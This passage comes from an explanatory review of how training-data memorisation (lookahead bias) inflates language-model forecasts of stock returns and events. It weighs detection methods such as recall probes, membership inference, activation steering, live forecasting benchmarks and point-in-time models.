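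LAP might simply be higher for headlines that are easy to classify. To check, the researchers controlled for the probability the model gave to its own good, bad or neutral label. Forecasts were better when this probability was higher, but δ was almost unchanged at 0.163. LAP therefore measures more than the model's confidence about the headline.

### Days that people remember because prices moved

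The interaction could also appear even if the model did not use its memory. Journalists write most about the days when news moves prices a lot, so the model is likely to remember those days best. Average LAP for the headlines peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile.

Suppose good news raises a share price by 0.14 points on a quiet day and 0.30 points on a dramatic one, and bad news lowers it by the same amounts. A model labels each headline correctly from its wording alone, but it answers the recall probe with a direction only for the dramatic days. The regression would then give φ = 0.14 and δ = 0.16, almost exactly the published estimates, although memory contributed nothing to the forecasts. The date effects wouldn't prevent this, because they adjust for the average return on a day, not for how strongly headlines move prices that day.

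Gao and colleagues' proof that δ reveals contamination excludes this case because it assumes that LAP is independent of both the return an informed forecaster would have expected and the surprise that followed. They defend the second assumption by pointing out that the recall probe contains no information about the outcome, but the training text does. The press wrote about Kodak for months because its share price had surged, so the size of the surprise helped determine how well the model remembered it.

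Their other defense is to repeat the test on data from after the cutoff. They argue that if LAP merely reflected how prominent a company or a day was, the interaction should at least partly persist when the model can't have memorized the outcomes. Neither interaction was statistically significant after the cutoff, with t-statistics of 1.06 for headlines and 1.35 for capital spending.

This check is weaker than it sounds, because LAP hardly varied after the cutoff. Its standard deviation in the 2024 headline sample was about 0.0000057. The estimated δ was 10,172, so a one-standard-deviation increase in LAP added 0.058 points to the effect of a forecast step, nearly as much as the 0.067 before the cutoff. For capital spending, the same calculation gives 0.091 points after the cutoff and 0.065 before. The estimates after the cutoff are therefore similar or larger in size, but too imprecise to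 distinguish from zero. The 95% interval for headlines runs from about −0.05 to 0.16. If tiny differences in LAP still track prominence after the cutoff, prominence would be expected to produce results like these, but they are also compatible with no effect.

Two other results from after the cutoff count against a simple memory explanation. P(up) − P(down) still predicted capital spending (t = 2.98), although the model couldn't have read about those quarters. That score may have reflected general knowledge of which companies invest heavily, since the regression compared companies within an industry rather than each company with itself over time. A one-step increase in the headline forecast was associated with a return 0.436 points higher in 2024, about twice the figure for 2012 to 2023. Conditions evidently differ enough between periods to change the forecast's effect by more than the estimated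 contribution of recall.

A more convincing check would combine Llama's LAP with forecasts from a model trained only on earlier text. If that model's forecasts were also better on high-LAP days, prominence would be at least part of the explanation. Without such a comparison, the interaction is good reason to suspect that the forecasts relied on memory, but it doesn't prove it.

### Why a zero would not clear a model

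The forecasts could have relied on memory even if δ had been zero. The headline might have prompted the model to recall things that the date-only question did not, or the model might have remembered every case about equally well, leaving no contrast to measure.

A subtler problem comes from the way Gao and colleagues describe contamination:

forecast = μ + γ × L × ε

Here μ is the return one could have expected from the news, ε is the surprise, L is how strongly the model has memorized the case, and γ is how much of that memory enters the forecast. The test looks for γ above zero by asking whether returns rise more steeply with the forecast when L is larger. According to the model, the slope is

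(σμ² + γLσε²) / (σμ² + γ²L²σε²)

where σμ² and σε² are the variances of μ and ε. If both variances are 1 and γ is 0.5, the slope is 1 for a forgotten case and 1.2 for a fully memorized one, so the test works.

If γ is 1, however, the slope for a fully memorized case is again 1, because the forecast equals the outcome. Honest forecasts have much larger errors, but a forecast one point higher still goes with a return one point higher on average. The slope shows only whether forecasts are on the right scale, so it cannot distinguish perfect recall from honest forecasting in this case.

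Gao and colleagues exclude this case and also assume that the slope never falls as recall increases. They say researchers can check this assumption by estimating the slope separately for different levels of LAP. The assumption can easily fail for share prices, where surprises are much larger than predictable changes. If σε² is 100 times σμ² and γ is 0.5, the slope is 1 when L is 0, 5.5 when L is 0.2 and about 2 when L is 1. In a sample where L ranged from 0.2 to 1, δ would be negative even though memory affected every forecast.

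### Doing this with answers only

An evaluator who can't see token probabilities can estimate LAP more coarsely by asking the recall question repeatedly, as Gao and colleagues suggest. With 20 repetitions and a true LAP of 0.5, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.11. Such errors tend to make the interaction look smaller than it is, so more repetitions are worthwhile.

The audit in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* also needs only a model's answers. For each claim in the model's explanation, Zhang and colleagues calculate a *Shapley value*, which is the average change in the forecast when they add that claim to different sets of the other claims. They then compute the share of the total influence that comes from claims nobody could have known at the forecast date. When the models were given only an instruction to respect that date, the share was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.7% for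 Kimi-K2.5 and 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B. On questions that resolved after all three models' cutoffs, the share was between 0.2% and 0.6%.

The contrast suggests that some explanations did contain later knowledge, but the low percentages don't show that this knowledge had little influence on the forecasts. A model can still remember a claim after it is deleted from the explanation. If the model remembers who won an election, it may give the same forecast whether or not the explanation mentions the winner, and the claim about the winner then gets a Shapley value near zero.

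### Subtracting what the model recalls

Kotawala tried to subtract the contribution of memory from models' sentiment scores. The prompt named a month and asked what investor sentiment about US shares had been, on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 77 months had a correlation of 0.74 with actual market returns. Kotawala then used the returns that Sonnet recalled for those months to predict its scores, and kept only the part of each score that those returns didn't predict. The correlation between this remainder and actual returns was 0.02. For Opus 4.7, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.02. By Kotawala's measure, recall accounted for 99.9% of the link between scores and returns in both models.

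That figure means much less than it seems to, because Sonnet's recalled returns had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones. Subtracting them removes almost everything that any score could have in common with actual returns. If a survey of investors carried out at the time also had a correlation of 0.74 with returns, and its errors were unrelated to Sonnet's, subtracting Sonnet's recalled returns would reduce the survey's correlation to about 0.04. Kotawala's measure would then attribute 99.7% of the survey's accuracy to Sonnet's memory, even though the survey was done before Sonnet existed.

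Kotawala's check on older data points to a source for the sentiment scores other than recalled returns. For 30 months between 1926 and 1965, Sonnet's recalled returns had a correlation of only 0.31 with the actual returns. Yet a one-point higher market return went with a sentiment score 0.061 higher, compared with 0.066 in the modern sample. Kotawala suggests that the model was drawing on general accounts of periods such as the Great Depression, which would show that investors had been gloomy even if the model couldn't recall a particular month's return.

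Still, the experiment shows that asking for "sentiment" can bring out knowledge of returns even if the prompt never mentions them. The model had only a date to work from, so the correlation of 0.74 can't reflect forecasting skill, and using these scores in a trading backtest would introduce lookahead bias. This is true whether the model remembered a number or a story. But the prompt was about the past and included no news to interpret, so the experiment can't show how far recall drives a forecast made from evidence.

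### Guessing which texts were in the training data

*Membership inference* means guessing whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from how predictable the text is to the model. If this worked, an evaluator could discard forecasts about cases covered in the training data. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on seven open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, using five scoring methods and 42,800 prompts about 50 large US companies. One prompt, for example, might be the opening of a sentence that reports Apple's closing price on a given day.

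For each prompt, the researchers tested whether the scores could be used to identify the models whose training periods included the date in question. Two of the five methods reached 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the newer models, which also had later cutoffs, assigned higher probability to almost any text than GPT-2 did, so the scores mostly reflected which model was being tested. After the researchers adjusted for each model's typical score, all five methods fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

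One small model, TinyLlama, seemed to be an exception, because its scores separated dates before its cutoff from later ones at 0.93. Among dates within three months of the cutoff, the figure fell to 0.38. Memory should have produced a clear break at the cutoff, so gradual changes over time probably explain the 0.93. The researchers also built a combined score that separated the two groups perfectly, but only because it included the time between each date and the cutoff, which they had used to define the groups.

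These results are strong evidence against using such scores to filter forecasts, and Roy and colleagues withdrew a claim in an earlier version of their paper that filtering improved trading results. The results are weaker evidence that the models had memorized nothing detectable, because the researchers counted a prompt as part of a model's training period if its date preceded the cutoff, even though the model may never have read about that company on that day. They acknowledge a similar problem with a set of old news sentences, which were less predictable for three of the seven models than prompts from after their cutoffs.

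Even a perfect membership test would show only whether a model was trained on an article, not whether it learned the outcome. The recall probe behind LAP prompts the model for the outcome itself, so it comes closer to measuring what matters for a forecast.

### Changing the model from the inside

Someone with access to a model's weights can alter the model's internal activity while it answers and see whether the forecast changes. This method compares the same case with and without the alteration, so it avoids the main weakness of the regression, which compares famous days with obscure ones.

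*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) does this for test questions, not forecasts. It identifies neurons that seem to be involved in retrieving memorized answers, then makes them more or less active. This changed accuracy on test sets that had leaked into the training data, but had no systematic effect on clean ones. A researcher could run the same experiment on forecasts. If making such neurons less active lowered accuracy on old questions but didn't change it on questions from after the cutoff, that would be much stronger evidence of recall than a positive δ.

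Other work looks for the boundary between reasoning and recall in a model's internal activity. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) argues that one direction, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, controls the balance between the two. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for facts. But this sorts questions by type, so a request to forecast Kodak's share price may look like a reasoning question inside the model even if the model answers from memory.

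Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, studied forecasts directly. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. To find relevant features, they asked models about events that people had bet on. They counted an answer as "time-aware" if the model chose the favorite at the time, and as lookahead bias if it chose the eventual outcome when that hadn't been the favorite. This rule is rough, since a good forecaster sometimes picks an outsider that wins.

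They then strengthened or weakened these features while the models predicted company takeovers. They asked a model which companies Microsoft might want to buy as of January 2021, and 7 of 8 answers included the games company Activision Blizzard. Microsoft announced that purchase a year later. When they strengthened a time-awareness feature, 3 of 8 answers included Activision. Weakening the features associated with lookahead bias had no useful effect.

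The model's written reasoning shows that the change didn't remove its memory. In one of the altered answers, it recalled that Microsoft had bought Activision, noted that nobody knew this in January 2021, and left Activision out. It then recalled that Microsoft had made a failed bid for the chat company Discord in May 2021 and put Discord first on its list. This answer counted as an improvement because it didn't name Activision, even though it also relied on later knowledge.

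The alterations also didn't reliably change the models' answers to the betting questions. Merchant and Levy suspect that the models may not have stored what people expected at the time, and so had no historical forecast to use once the actual outcome was suppressed.

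## Testing models that cannot know the outcome

A model can't recall an outcome that nobody had written about when its training ended. Evaluators can therefore ask an existing model about events after its training, or use a *point-in-time model*, trained only on text dated before a chosen day. Asking about later events tests the model people use, but few events have happened since a new model's training. Evaluators can test a point-in-time model on decades of questions, but it is a different and usually much weaker model.

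### Why it matters when someone makes a prediction

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory was built to fit it. They call the second case *accommodation*. Mendeleev's periodic table fitted about sixty known elements and left gaps for unknown ones. Chemists discovered gallium in 1875 and scandium in 1879, and both had roughly the properties he had predicted. Some philosophers think these discoveries supported the table more than the known elements did. Others, including John Stuart Mill, held that it makes no difference whether the theory or the facts came first, because both are the same either way.

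The philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example with coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one and gets the first 99 right. The two lists may be identical, but only the person who predicted the tosses deserves much trust about the last one. Ninety-nine correct predictions are hard to explain unless that person can somehow tell how the coin will land, whereas writing down results after seeing them requires no such ability.

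A language model that answers questions about the past may remember the outcomes. For the model that got 39 of 40 yes-or-no questions right, recall explains the score as well as 97% forecasting skill does if the training text included the outcomes. If the events happened after training, a model without forecasting skill would have to guess. If guesses are right half the time, the probability of getting exactly 39 right is 40 × 0.5⁴⁰, or about 4 in 100 billion, compared with 0.37 for a forecaster who is right 97% of the time.

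Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that predictions are better evidence when someone who already has the data might fit a theory to it too closely. By that reasoning, a model whose training text ends in 2010 can still make a genuine prediction about 2015, even though 2015 has passed, because the outcome could not have influenced the model.

### How many unseen questions are enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is more accurate on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. Let Δ be the true difference in accuracy, p the accuracy on later questions and n the number of later questions. If there are many more earlier questions, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the later ones, and the standard error of the measured difference is about

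SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Lopez-Lira and colleagues use this to calculate the *power* of the test, which is the probability that it detects the difference:

power = Φ(Δ / SE − z)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Several of their own tests covered only 17 months after the cutoff. With 17 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.121. If the true difference is 10 percentage points, the power is Φ(0.825 − 1.645), or about 21%, so the test would miss the difference about four times out of five. The table shows how many questions from after the cutoff are needed to reach 80% power.

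| True difference in accuracy | Later questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 619 |
| 10 points | 155 |
| 20 points | 39 |
| 30 points | 18 |

If a model is right 60% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time, a researcher needs about 153 unseen questions for an 80% chance of detecting the model's skill.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use a small sample of questions from after the cutoff to check results from before it. If the later sample is large enough to be informative, it should be the main test.

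This applies when an answer is either right or wrong and the difference is moderate. Measuring the size of a model's errors can reveal more. Seventeen months of GPT-4o's payroll figures were more than enough to show a break at the cutoff.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about US politics and the economy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who guessed the winner correctly would tend to do well on all of them. If questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative is

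n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, 155 questions in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.25 within each group, carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. The power to detect a 10-point difference falls from 80% to about 55%.

Related questions can also put a reckless forecaster at the top of a ranking. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that either candidate is equally likely to win. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster assumes one candidate will win and answers every question 0.9 or 0.1 to match. That forecaster scores 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, which averages 0.41. If many models gamble like this, the best score will almost certainly belong to one that got lucky. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models do this, and recommend testing forecasters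 over several separate periods, with a different forecast date for each.

### Similar scores before and after the cutoff

Similar scores before and after a model's cutoff don't show that memory didn't help it, though some researchers take them as a sign of this. With few later questions, researchers may miss a real difference. Even with unlimited questions, the scores could match if the earlier questions were harder and memory made up the difference. Suppose that, without any memory of outcomes, a model would have had a Brier score of 0.22 on the earlier questions and 0.18 on the later ones. If memory improved the earlier score to 0.18, the two scores would be the same.

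Zhang and Stadie prove a general version of this. Let m be the model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff, and m₀ the score it would have had using only legitimate information. If leaked knowledge never makes the average worse, its benefit is

B = m₀ − m ≥ 0

The test measures the model's error score, m, but not m₀, the score it would have had without leaked knowledge, which could be anything from m to 1. If m is 0.15, leaked knowledge could have lowered the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. A reduction near 0.85 is absurd, because the model would have to be confidently wrong about nearly everything without leaked knowledge. A reduction of 0.05 is quite plausible, though, and asking more questions of the same kind can't rule it out.

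A gap between the two scores can also be misleading. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the model's Brier scores with those of human crowds. Four of the five models did significantly better in the earlier half, by up to 0.061 points. The models could not have memorized the outcomes, so the researchers attribute the difference to fresher knowledge.

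The Polymarket study by Li and colleagues shows why a second model is useful for comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.211 on markets that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.183 on markets that resolved after June 2025 (lower is better). Qwen2.5 32B, with an estimated cutoff of October 2023, also improved, from 0.231 to 0.210. The later markets may just have been easier, so Claude's better score on them doesn't rule out some help from memory on the earlier ones.

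The improvements of Opus and Qwen differ by 0.007 points, in the opposite direction from what memory would produce. This is slight evidence against memory, but the uncertainty in each score is larger than that difference. Li and colleagues also used markets going back to 2021, so Qwen itself may have seen some of the earlier outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie formalize this kind of subtraction, which economists call *difference-in-differences*. It works if the comparison model has no leaked knowledge and its legitimate knowledge fades with time in the same way as the tested model's. They show that a poorly matched comparison model can distort the estimate. They found no significant benefit from leaked knowledge in Qwen3.5-35B when they compared it with GPT-5, but the estimated benefit rose to 0.055 points when they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model.

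### A jump at the cutoff

If legitimate knowledge fades gradually but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, a sudden worsening there is a sign of memory, as with the drops that GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed at different dates. Zhang and Stadie therefore estimate

jump = average loss just after the cutoff − average loss just before it

To check that the method works, researchers planted outcomes in a model. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model on 95 million tokens each, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated what had happened. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

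The Brier score of the copy that had read the outcomes was better than the other's by about 0.01 points on questions with one document and by 0.063 on questions with 64. On questions with no documents, the two copies scored the same. The benefit was also much larger for surprising outcomes. With 64 documents, it was 0.010 points on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest.

A vague memory can bring most of the benefit of a perfect one. If memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the squared error falls by a fraction

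1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Moving halfway to the outcome removes 75% of the squared error.

The jump in score at the cutoff was 0.052 points for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other, so the method detected the planted knowledge. But reading the outcomes had improved the earlier forecasts by an average of only 0.024 points per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which apparently made the model lean toward "no" on later questions and worsened its score after the cutoff. A jump can therefore exaggerate how much memory improved the earlier forecasts.

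A model's training cutoff can overstate or understate what the model knows. The model may know little about the last few months before the cutoff if journalists had written little about them. It may also know the answer to a question that officially resolves after the cutoff, because some events are practically settled earlier. For example, an election authority may certify a result in January that was widely known in November. A model with a December cutoff could then recall the winner.

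Zhang and Stadie tested four leading models for jumps at their own cutoffs by comparing them with models that had later cutoffs. They found no significant jump, but could reliably have detected only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11 points or more. A separate comparison, with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made before the outcomes occurred, showed a jump for GPT-5.5. Its advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 points at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is good evidence of some leaked knowledge, though there were only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff.

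### How later information gets back in

A model's training data may include the outcomes of questions from after its stated cutoff, because stated cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff or using the model's release date instead, since a model can't have been trained on text that appeared after its release. Using the release date leaves fewer questions to test.

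Developers can still add newer facts to a model's hidden instructions after its training ends. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot, whose training ended in November 2024, reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on January 20, 2025.

Many forecasting systems search the web, so an evaluator running a retrospective test has to restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. Search engines are bad at filtering by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October.

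A modern search engine's ranking can also leak later information, even if the pages themselves contain none. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Those pages may have been written entirely before the cutoff, but a forecaster who saw them ranked so high might suspect that the laboratory later became important.

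Filtering out pages that mention later events can still make a forecasting test too easy. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reported that a deal would go ahead, then updated the article when the deal collapsed. Removing the updated article also removes the misleading report that a forecaster would have read at the time. It is safer to search a fixed archive of pages with reliable dates, using a simple method, such as word matching, that hasn't learned from later events.

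Question sets can leak answers even to a model with no memory of the outcomes and no web search. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher using the question in a retrospective test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knew the date of the test could therefore work out that the answer was "no".

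A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve early only if the answer is "yes". If a test includes such questions because they have already resolved, a model that leans toward "yes" will do well on them even if it doesn't know when the test is taking place. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way. In another set, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had already resolved. They recommend including a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers by now.

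Writing questions from later news reports also creates clues to the answers. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened or they had altered a question about something that had. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. They also found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

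Question sets built from news also omit some reasonable questions. For example, someone in 2024 could have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed in early 2025, the answer is zero, but few journalists would still be writing about it by the third quarter, so the question would probably never enter the set.

### Live forecasting in late 2026

Live tests avoid most of these problems because nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer. In an early test, Schoenegger and Park (*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, 2023) entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023. On 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the human crowd. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%.

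*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that regularly issues sets of questions about events that haven't happened yet. At the start, expert forecasters outperformed the best model (p < 0.001). The human standard is the median forecast of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put their lead at 0.017 Brier points and predicted that models would match them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

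It happened sooner, by July 2026, when Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with web search. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. However, the superforecasters had answered different questions, in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set was.

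Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scoring scale, where zero would be a tie. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.935), but such a close result doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, because differences between questions are large. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual ranking, professionals took the top four places.

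*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. The cup is open to the public. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Most of these forecasters are specialized systems, but Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

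These results rule out recall of the outcomes, but a system can still do well by repeating other people's forecasts. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents on a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens amounts to a forecast of about 36%. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this criticism, but the correlation does suggest that the model added little of its own.

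Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a forecaster would do by handing the price back unchanged. ForecastBench reports scores on the *Brier Index*, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100 after an adjustment for difficulty. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. In August 2026, the scores on market questions were:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
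| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own test models lack the tools that competing systems use. Without seeing the market price, these models did little better than if they had always answered 50%. When they were shown the price, their forecasts were less accurate than the price itself.

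Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market, while none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This test is a little harsh because it compared forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which was newer and more accurate than the price forecasters saw. Cassi AI's system beat the newer price by 0.022 Brier points (p = 0.004 before the correction). Other people had already singled out this system, so the result is fairly good evidence that it adds something to the market's forecast.

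Whether a model has forecasting skill therefore depends on the baseline. Many systems now do far better than always answering 50%, and some match superforecasters, but few have shown that they can improve on a market price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so it's fair for a system to use them, but a good score then doesn't show how well the system would forecast something that has no market.

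The live economic forecasts that Zhao and colleagues collected raise the same issue. Their main score asks how well a model's forecasts would have predicted the stock market's reaction to each official figure:

score = (E_consensus − E_model) / (E_consensus + E_model)

Each E is a sum of squared errors in predicting the market's return around the announcement, using either the model's forecast or the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. A score of 0 means the two forecasts did equally well. GPT-5, the best of the four models, tied with the economists. A model that copied the economists' forecasts would also score exactly 0, but the researchers ran three tests for copying and found no sign of it.

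The models also kept forecasting for five days after each official figure was released, and their estimates quickly settled on that figure. A live test with web search therefore has to stop collecting forecasts before the outcome is published.

### Models trained only on earlier text

Live tests can't show whether a model could have predicted the 2008 crisis. An old commercial model can be tested on past events that happened after its training. Researchers have tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose training ended in September 2021, which leaves more than five years of such events. But these models are much weaker than current ones, and they still can't be tested on 2008.

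A point-in-time model is a direct attempt to build θₜ, the parameters that training on text up to date t would have produced. For their DatedGPT models, Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the date a program collected them. This keeps out text written after that date, but it doesn't give a page's true age. A page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s.

Teaching such a model to follow instructions can introduce later knowledge, because the examples usually come from people or models that know what happened next. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write questions and answers from each year's pages, then kept only those made up entirely of words from the source page and a fixed list of words such as "and" or "they". This should keep out later facts, but modern models also chose the pages and questions, and they may have favored subjects that later became important.

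The resulting models seem to lack knowledge of later events. When asked about Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic released in February 2025, the 2024 model made up a wrong answer. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted text from different years and found a clear change at its cutoff.

In the headline test, the latest DatedGPT model's labels had only a small advantage over those of the earlier models. A simulated trading strategy based on the labels had a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to how much returns vary) of 3.20 with the earlier models and 3.65 with the latest one. For PIT-4B, a point-in-time family by Kelly and co-authors, the ratios were 3.37 and 3.52. These gaps are also modest, and ordinary differences between training runs could account for part of them.

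Comparisons with ordinary models of similar size also suggest a modest bias. A one-standard-deviation increase in the labels of the earlier DatedGPT models predicted a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher, compared with 0.295 points for Llama 3.2 3B, whose training data could have covered most of the events. The figure was 0.296 points for the earlier PIT-4B models and 0.269 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. If training on text about later events gave a large advantage in this task, the ordinary models should have done much better than the others. The study that sorted market news with ChronoBERT also found modest lookahead bias, though its evidence was weaker.

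These findings apply to judging and sorting news, not to questions that give only a date, for which GPT-4o reproduced decades of unemployment figures almost exactly. Small models may also memorize much less than large ones, so even if a model with a few billion parameters has a modest bias, a leading model could have a larger one in the same task.

The main drawback of point-in-time models is that they are small. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, and PIT-4B has 4 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the DatedGPT models that Yan and colleagues report in detail got about 23% to 24% right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Ordinary models of similar size did about as badly, so the low scores are probably due to size rather than the missing years of training data.

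Quality also varies a lot between model families. ChronoGPT, by He and co-authors, lost 81% of head-to-head comparisons with DatedGPT on following instructions. In the headline test, labels from its instruction-trained version predicted a return only 0.058 points higher per standard deviation, even though its training text was just as free of later events. Researchers who used only ChronoGPT might conclude that headlines contain little information about the next day's returns, when the model was bad at reading them.

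Even a much better point-in-time model would not show what GPT-4o would have forecast without knowing the outcome. That would require a model trained with OpenAI's method on the text OpenAI would have had at the time. If a small model that can't know the outcome predicts it from a headline, the headline contained enough information, and a larger model could have reached the same answer without recalling it. A small model's failure is less informative, because a more capable model trained on the same earlier text might still have succeeded.
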